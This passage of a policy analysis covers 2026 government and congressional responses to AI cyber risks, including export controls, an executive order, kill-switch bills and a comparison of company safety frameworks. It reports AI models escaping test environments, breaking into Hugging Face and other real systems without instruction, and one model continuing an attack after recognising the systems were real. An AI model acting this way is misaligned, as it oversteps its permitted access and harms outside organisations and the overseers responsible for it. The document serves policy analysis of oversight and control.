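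Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. The department had previously advised that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique it had been shown amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cites a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

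OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to release GPT-5.6. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios runs, asked the company to offer the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the strongest version had not reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber risk, because in tests on two web browsers it found the beginnings of an attack but could not complete one. After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced a general release for July 9.

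Alarm about hacking probably explains why both OpenAI and Anthropic faced restrictions, and bad relations with the government help to explain why Anthropic's were so much harsher. Hostility to Anthropic would not explain why OpenAI was not free to release GPT-5.6 on time. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI had worked with the White House on the release for weeks and received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order on a Friday evening. Anthropic had already fought with the Pentagon, and officials who spoke to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) complained as much about the company's attitude as about its models.

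### What the June order covers

The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about three dangers: attacks on government and private computer systems, theft of American technology by foreign adversaries, and criminals who use AI to break into computers. It assigns these tasks:

| Lead officials or agencies | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems; Secretary of War | Give priority to defending national security and military computers | 30 days |
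| Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | Strengthen civilian government defences, expand AI-based defensive tools, and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get them | 30 days |
| Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others | Set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | 30 days |
| Office of Management and Budget | Look for existing grant money for detecting flaws with AI | 30 days |
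| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary system for early government access | 60 days |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking | None |

None of these tasks concerns loss of control, active or gradual. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" only if its hacking ability passes a threshold that the NSA's director applies, so a model that deceived its overseers but was a poor hacker would not be covered. Officials could have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company gave it to other trusted partners. They could use some of that time to test for deception, but the order does not call for this. The section on crime covers people who use AI agents to break into computers, but not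 agents that break in without anyone intending it.

According to Digital Spirits, Anthropic's technical account of Mythos in April described the model breaking out of a test environment and posting on public web pages without instruction. Officials therefore had reason at the time to worry about both misuse and active loss of control, but the order dealt only with misuse.

TechTarget presents the order as part of a wider pattern in which governments deal with security threats first because existing agencies know how to handle them. It contrasts the order with a survey of 272 experts led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continue. Even with better precautions, they still put five above that level, including unemployment and inequality,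 and the concentration of power. Both are close to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The survey counted economic losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a fairly low threshold for the world economy, so its percentages sound more alarming than they are. It also shows only that the order leaves out some risks, not that Mythos drew attention away from them. The administration had favored removing restrictions on AI since January 2025, so an order on unemployment or concentrated power was unlikely with or without Mythos.

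The order might even speed up gradual loss of control. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. After the Chinese campaign, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, had said that human defenders alone could not keep up with AI-run attacks. He may well be right, and a hospital that refuses AI defences could be making a serious mistake. But each organisation that adopts these defences gives AI more decisions to make, and the order does not require anyone to check whether the organisation could still protect itself if the AI failed.

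The order also provides no new money. It makes every task subject to available funds and directs the budget office to search existing grant programmes. After 2001, the growth of biodefence did little harm to other research budgets because Congress added money. Agencies that must do more cyber work with the same funds are more likely to take staff from something else. CISA and the NSA would probably take them from other security work, since neither had a leading role in studying loss of control.

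### Alarm and rivalry around CAISI

The order does not name CAISI, although Transformer reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the new testing system, through the director of NIST. CAISI had setbacks in the months before and after the order, not all for the same reason.

Politics best explains why its first new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted only four days in April. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, but MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Neither explanation mentions his views on hacking or loss of control. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first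 term, replaced him.

In May the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, days or weeks after announcing them. It gave no reason, so there is little basis for attributing the removal to either the hacking scare or a rival office. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was continuing its tests and research as before, and it later tested GPT-5.6.

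The ban on publishing is most clearly connected to the alarm. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability might help attackers. Senator Ted Budd accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out in his letter that the centre's public reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

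The order explains why the ban began better than it explains why the ban lasted. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November ABC News reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing, three months after Congress began asking why. By then the administration may have preferred to keep the results to itself, or no official may have had both the authority and the wish to lift the ban.

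Several offices were competing for that authority. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had acted too slowly. Transformer lists seven officials who weighed in on the response to Mythos, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick, and none of them worked at CAISI. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence on the decision. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the government had acted.

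Fall resigned in July. When the White House announced a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle, it did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS' *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and Burns lost his job, so the timing of the invitation is consistent with both alarm about hacking and distrust of the centre.

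The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) offers a broader explanation, that the administration had weakened its own agencies and was open to pressure from outside interests. This fits the shortage of experienced people in offices other than CAISI. David Sacks, the president's main AI adviser, had stepped down in March, and by June his colleague Sriram Krishnan and one of Cairncross's senior advisers were also preparing to leave.

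Mythos probably made the testing of AI models important enough to fight over, with rivalry and distrust of Anthropic then deciding who controlled it. The new testing system favours hacking over loss of control because it is led by the Treasury and two security agencies whose task is to measure cyber abilities, although nobody appears to have weighed the two risks and chosen hacking. Similarly, after September 11, FEMA's preparedness grants went to an office that specialised in terrorism. However, no public evidence shows that anyone at CAISI left work on loss of control to do cyber tests. The government as a whole seems to have made that work a smaller share of its AI testing by adding cyber tasks.

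### Gains for work on slower risks

The hacking scare also helped CAISI. In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the centre in law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that growing awareness of cyber risks and the chaotic response to Mythos had increased interest in such measures. Congress had funded the centre before Mythos, so the scare was probably not the only reason for the bill, but it made more members care about a small technical office.

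Most of the duties in the bill concern misuse and security. The text, House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), tells the centre to reduce misuse, study attacks on AI systems and evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It does not mention loss of control, but several provisions could help with it:

- The centre would support standards for robustness and interpretability, which could help researchers detect a model that deceives its overseers.
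- The commerce secretary would report every year on abilities that AI systems might plausibly gain in the coming years, and not only on those they already have. This loosens the demand that a risk be demonstrable.
- The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy, which Fall did not have when officials decided what to do about Mythos.
- The director could publish evaluations, but would not have to.

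These provisions would mainly help with active loss of control. The most useful one for gradual loss of control is a general instruction to measure AI risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The word "including" allows other subjects, so a director could use the instruction to study how heavily banks or hospitals depend on AI. But a director under pressure to test the next model for hacking could also ignore it.

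Money would make the second outcome more likely. The bill's $20 million a year is less than IFP thought even a limited version of the centre would need, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 on specially hired technical experts. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and let the centre oversee independent auditors of AI companies, but a dispute over whether it should override state laws has nearly ended its chances of passing in this Congress.

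The other possible gain is testing before release, which is already happening. Scientists with early access to a model to test its hacking can also look for deception or attempts to avoid oversight, as the British institute's cyber tests showed. But the practice has a weak legal basis. The June order forbids using its framework to create a compulsory licence, and when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the company had never needed permission. The House bill would not change this, because it gives the centre no enforcement powers and bars governments from using what companies share with it to regulate them. Anthropic says it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Until Congress passes such a law, a company could stop cooperating or the White House could lose interest before anyone uses the access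 to study a slower risk.

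## AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026

On July 21, 2026, seven weeks after the president signed the order on AI and cybersecurity, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models, which had reduced safeguards, were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

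Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By July 30 the company had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), testers had given Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access, deliberately or by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment.

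Another case emerged in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks without saying so.

Before that summer, active loss of control was known mostly from laboratory results and forecasts, while misuse had already caused documented incidents with victims. The break-in at Hugging Face was such an incident for active loss of control. It fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, even though the damage was small, because it was sudden and unusual, it harmed an identifiable company, and officials learned its cause at the same time as the public. Gradual loss of control is as hard to notice as before, and it now competes for attention with two vivid threats, misuse and active loss of control, instead of one.

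### Letters, subpoenas and bills

On July 23, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government quickly order a company to turn off a dangerous AI system. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the bill as a response to the disclosure.

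Two letters to OpenAI followed on August 3. In one, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, one from each party, requested a briefing (House Homeland Security Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). They worried that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in time (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also complained that safeguards against misuse can stop defenders from using AI to investigate an attack. The subcommittee already dealt with hacking and had helped run the December 2025 hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud services. It now added active loss of control to its work.

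In the other letter, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, protect employees who reported problems, and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it had the tests under control (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena.

Meeting the demand to stop testing could leave companies knowing less about how their models behave when nobody is directing them. Half of what the British AI Security Institute published on loss of control, starting with its Mythos evaluation, came from tests of hacking ability or simulated attacks. Stopping such tests would, however, make a company less likely to cause another break-in.

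House Democrats added to the pressure on August 10, when 29 members wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Another letter, from 19 members, asked the Speaker of the House to schedule hearings with both chief executives. MeriTalk quotes a line in it about AI that "threatens to displace millions of American workers". This was the closest any of the August letters came to discussing gradual loss of control, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute partly to the replacement of workers. However, the members raised displacement as a jobs problem and did not ask the companies about it.

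OpenAI replied on August 31. Rep. Greg Casar, who had led the letter to the company, called the reply "insufficient" and said it revealed significant security errors, according to his office.

Congress then ran short of time. The Senate was in recess until September 14, and Irwin found members occupied with other business while new incidents came to light. When they returned, they faced urgent warnings but agreed on little (eNCA, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act*, 2026). By Saxena's count in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor. The committees had worked in parallel, but the full House had to take up issues one at a time, a limit that Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues described.

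Senators made stronger demands in September. On September 3, Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes this as unusual agreement between the parties.

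A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter (ARI, 2026) cites the summer's escapes as the reason and lists rules on chatbots and children among other measures it says deserve attention. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that anger about chatbots and children would win support for audits, but the coalition's family and consumer groups backed audits because of the escapes.

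### Washington, Brussels and London

On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that set these dates (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The June order also put a security official in charge.

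The deadline may strain a small workforce. OpenAI's outside investigators were METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, and Anthropic was in talks with METR about a review of its own incidents. If the new auditors recruit people who study slower risks, that research could shrink even if its funding did not, like the work on ordinary infections in the example of the 100 microbiologists. No staffing figures show whether this has begun.

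By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month. The escapes are the obvious reason, but the Commission also could not have responded this way before August 2, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. Some lawyers think that an exemption for research may put the tests outside its authority anyway.

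Britain's proposal is broader. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that attackers were likely to breach British cyber defences and wanted more done about unauthorised AI agents.

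By December, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most capable models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
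- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties unintentionally. The government could also limit how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Concern about misuse helped to produce the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to support the Great American AI Act, according to the Institute for Law and AI. The FRONTIER Act came out of that larger proposal, according to her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Concern about misuse thus spilled over to AI risks in general, but not automatically to deception by models. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the draft Great American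 AI Act's definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, while the state laws the analysis examined include them.

### What the measures cover

An escape involves at least two problems: the test environment failed to contain the model, and the model behaved in ways its makers did not want. The table shows whether each of the main responses addresses either of these problems or the gradual handover of decisions to AI.

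| Response | Security of tests | Misaligned behaviour | Gradual handover of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee's letter | Yes, its main subject | Only briefly | No |
| State attorneys general's letter | Yes | Yes, through records of earlier misbehaviour | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes, once a model is already dangerous | No |
| EU's questions to the companies | Yes, their main subject | Possibly | No |
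| White House accord | Probably, through internal controls | Depends on what auditors examine | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | In part | Yes, through tests of models | No |
| Britain's proposed compact | In part, through independent checks | Yes, through human oversight | Possibly |

None of these responses is designed for gradual loss of control. Britain's compact comes closest, because a rule that people must always keep control could apply to a health service that depends on AI as well as to an escaped model. But Burnham's warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the compact is still a proposal. To cover gradual loss of control, it would need to specify which decisions people must be able to take back and who checks that they still can.

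The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of AI abilities, or a pause like the one Sanders wants, might slow the handover of decisions to AI by delaying better models, but would not stop it, because companies can keep handing decisions to the models they already have.

Gradual loss of control could also weaken the remedies for active loss of control. A kill switch is useful only if officials can accept the consequences of using it. Even the brief shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026 led one customer to sue. If hospitals, banks and power companies could no longer work without a model, the pressure to leave it running would be far greater. A government that wants a working kill switch therefore has a reason to measure dependence on AI, but the bill's sponsors presented it as a way to shut down rogue models.

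Some remedies may speed up the handover of control to AI. The attorneys general cite a Reuters report that OpenAI runs several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls for safeguards that work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves" and promises much more computing power for automated monitoring. This is probably necessary, because people cannot review everything that hundreds of agents do, but it means that people will rely on more AI to oversee AI, as hospitals will if they adopt AI defences under the June order. To keep control, people will still need to be able to tell when the monitoring has failed.

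### An alignment crisis or a security failure

What officials should do next depends partly on what went wrong. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe a split between AI safety researchers and security practitioners. Many safety researchers see an alignment crisis. They expect agents to learn to reason covertly as they become more capable, and such incidents to become more common and more damaging. Most security practitioners see companies that neglected basic precautions, and they do not think the attacks marked a new level of hacking ability.

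Better precautions would have kept the models inside their tests, but weak precautions do not explain why the models tried to get out or carried on once they had. Misalignment explains that behaviour better, but not why OpenAI took days to notice it. OpenAI blamed both misalignment and weak safeguards, and called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since it had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation.

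Anthropic has an interest in attributing the incidents to faulty tests, because a faulty test is easier to fix than a faulty model. Its account contains evidence for both explanations. An older Claude model continued its attack after recognising that the systems were probably real, while the newest one stopped after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic rightly warned that three incidents without a controlled comparison cannot establish that newer models behave better.

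Kapoor and Narayanan fall between the two communities but closer to the security side. They call the escapes "primarily a security story" and argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They consider the problem unsolved because more capable agents will need better controls. They would spend extra money on control rather than alignment because they expect it to achieve more there. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how companies organise their safety work.

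Kapoor and Narayanan disagree more broadly with safety researchers about what a rogue agent implies. They write that safety researchers assume such agents would create an endless list of dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead identify specific risks and build defences against each one, starting with hacking because agents can already do it by themselves. They also name biological risks and military AI.

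This approach has an advantage, because a hospital can prepare for a particular kind of attack much more easily than for loss of control in general. However, their examples are close to the list Lutnick gave CAISI and do not include gradual loss of control. It could be included, since it also involves specific risks, such as doctors becoming worse at finding tumours without AI, or a tax office being unable to process returns if its AI system failed. But somebody has to identify such risks before anyone can build defences, and this work gets the least attention.

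Kapoor and Narayanan also revised their earlier views, concluding that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They still think the evidence supports their expectation of gradual progress, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This is encouraging for active loss of control, but it offers little evidence about a gradual handover, in which nothing has to misbehave and there may be no incident to discover.

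### Why some warnings gain attention

Digital Spirits argued in August that almost nothing about the break-in at Hugging Face was new, and asked why officials had responded to it after ignoring so many earlier signs. It suggested that they responded because the source had authority. The earlier incidents allow a rough test of that explanation.

| Incident | Who presented it | Did AI break into outside systems without instructions? | Official response in the United States |
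|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign linked to China, November 2025 | Anthropic, in a dedicated report | No | One hearing |
| Attacks on Mexican agencies, early 2026 | Security firms | No | Little or none |
| Mythos leaving its test environment, April 2026 | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | No | Strong, but about hacking ability |
| JadePuffer, a ransomware operation run by AI, July 1, 2026 | Sysdig, a security firm | No | Little or none |
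| OpenAI model that left its test environment and posted on GitHub, July 20, 2026 | OpenAI | No | Little or none |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 21, 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Letters, a subpoena and bills |

A source's authority seems to help a disclosure get attention, but the brief reaction to Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign suggests that it is not enough. The best comparison is between OpenAI's two July disclosures. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described the GitHub incident only a day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The letters and bills that followed were about Hugging Face, where the difference was that a model had attacked someone else's systems.

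Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents as its own models five days later, and the known political response came after that. This fits the idea that the response depended on who disclosed the information, but OpenAI also added the most alarming fact, so the timing doesn't show whether politicians were responding to the source or to the new information.

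Digital Spirits also mentions that officials may have concentrated on OpenAI first because its models had shown more advanced hacking ability than Anthropic's. Anthropic's disclosure had also come only a day before the date on the subcommittee's letter. When members wrote to both companies a week later, the letter to OpenAI still had more signatures, 29 to 22.

The German website incident provides the missing comparison, because AI agents acted without instructions there and the company had not told the public. Half of Congress was away when Reuters reported it on September 4, and within days another warning drew attention away from it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm that followed.

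Coxon reported no new break-in, which suggests that a vivid incident is not always necessary either. Rozen reported for Reuters that lawmakers responded more broadly than they had to earlier safety warnings from staff at the same two companies, and that some of the lawmakers who responded seldom spoke forcefully about AI. The earlier critics had similar authority, but this time Congress had just spent a summer hearing about escapes. Warnings that accumulate quickly may work like the fast-moving indicators that DeLeo and colleagues described. The earlier incidents were probably not the only reason for the broader response, since Coxon's message also spread rapidly on social media two months before an election.

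The comparison is less reliable because Digital Spirits picked five of the six incidents in the table after it was clear which ones had attracted attention. A better test would be to rate each new incident by source, severity and victims on the day it becomes public, and only later count the official responses.

Some members of Congress were worried before any of the July disclosures. In April, according to Rep. Min's office, Eli Crane, a Republican, asked a panel of experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". By mid-2026, before the escapes became public, the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had counted 39 members who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. These 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats made up about 7 per cent of Congress, compared with a handful of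 members in early 2023.

The count is a poor measure of current attention. A member who mentioned AGI once in 2024 stays on the list after losing interest, so the total could rise while Congress spent less time on the subject. The count also combines different concerns. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a separate survey that used AI models to search and score members' statements, found roughly 20 who took AGI seriously. They included Rick Crawford, whose only concern was losing an AI race to China, and Brett Guthrie, who did not discuss existential risk. Hashim and Irwin report that in October Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The escapes may have changed his priorities, though one statement is weak evidence of that.

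Neither count identifies members who worry about gradual loss of control. Such a member would have little to show colleagues except statistics. Digital Spirits criticizes AI policy experts for expecting graphs of rising AI ability to persuade officials who know little about computers. A trusted source can make a statistic clearer, for example by reporting how many hospitals could still work for a week without AI, but it cannot supply a break-in with a victim and a date. The escapes had these details, which earlier warnings about AI models mostly lacked.

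## How AI companies divide their safety effort

A company can test its models for a risk long before any politician hears of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company plans to do if a model gains them. Each company sets thresholds in advance for the most serious abilities. Safety staff must check major new models against these thresholds, so the choice of thresholds determines much of their work.

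### What the three frameworks cover

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Thresholds linked to safeguards | Studied, or under lighter rules | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Long-range autonomy; hiding abilities in tests; self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons | Manipulation; gradual loss of control |
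| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | None listed | Cyberattacks; manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons; gradual loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation (exploratory); automated AI research | Stealth and situational awareness; a lower level of weapons risk | Gradual loss of control |

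All three frameworks cover active loss of control, but they rank it differently. Anthropic gives it a full threshold, which a model reaches when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind gives it a "tracked" level, one step below "critical". The company periodically assesses the risk from models at the tracked level, but requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only at critical levels. OpenAI mostly treats active loss of control as a subject for research.

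OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, had a threshold for "model autonomy". In April 2025, OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts and kept a threshold only for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had downgraded its threshold for self-replication in October 2024. Both changes came before anyone had reported a hacking campaign run mostly by AI, so alarm about such campaigns cannot explain the changes. OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

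Anthropic's thresholds now carry weaker commitments than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

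Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for hacking, even though hackers used its models in the two campaigns of 2025 and Mythos alarmed governments. The company restricted Mythos anyway, so a company's framework is only a partial guide to what it works on.

Law has filled some of the gaps. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements, and it covers all four risks on the EU's list. OpenAI uses "measurable thresholds" to make decisions about hacking. The European rules led it to include loss of control, but its levels for that risk "remain exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. Its approach to manipulation is also exploratory.

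Other companies' frameworks have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The paper called the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", because most companies offered research directions instead of safeguards. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks not already on their lists. The scores predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks and measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do.

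### Why gradual loss of control does not qualify

OpenAI sets a threshold for a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual loss of control might meet the last criterion despite being slow, since people may not be able to reverse it. It fits "measurable" less well, because OpenAI requires tests of the model to closely track the potential harm, and here the harm depends on the organisation using the model. The same model might be harmless in a hospital that keeps trained staff in reserve but dangerous in one that has let them go.

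Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes close to addressing slower risks because it covers systems that people rely on heavily, and Anthropic expects it to apply one day to AI in government. But its concern is sabotage by the AI, so a ministry's complete dependence on an obedient system would not raise concern. Google DeepMind refers to "structural risks" and warns that AI able to automate research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, but it has no threshold for structural risks themselves.

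Google DeepMind is unusually open about how its decisions depend on how slowly a harm develops. It argues that harm from manipulation would develop slowly and that society could defend itself, and that both points count against expensive security for the model, though it still recommends the same security level as for hacking. The argument is reasonable if people notice the harm early enough to use the extra time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people won't notice a gradual loss of control in time.

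Outside researchers have also set human disempowerment aside. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of loss of control and proposed one with three degrees of severity. They left out disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". But they expect economic pressure to give AI systems wider permissions in more important settings, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which one malfunction could cause loss of control. They advise giving each system only the permissions it needs, which would also slow the handover of decisions to AI.

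OpenAI's leaders have addressed the broader question outside the frameworks. In the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The essay contains no rule that safety staff can test, though it could lead to one.

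### What became of the 20 per cent

None of the three companies appears to publish how many staff or how much computing power it assigns to each risk. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to solve the problem within four years.

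The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was based on OpenAI's computing power in mid-2023. If that computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the total. This would be dilution by the definitions used for staff, and it would follow from the terms OpenAI had set.

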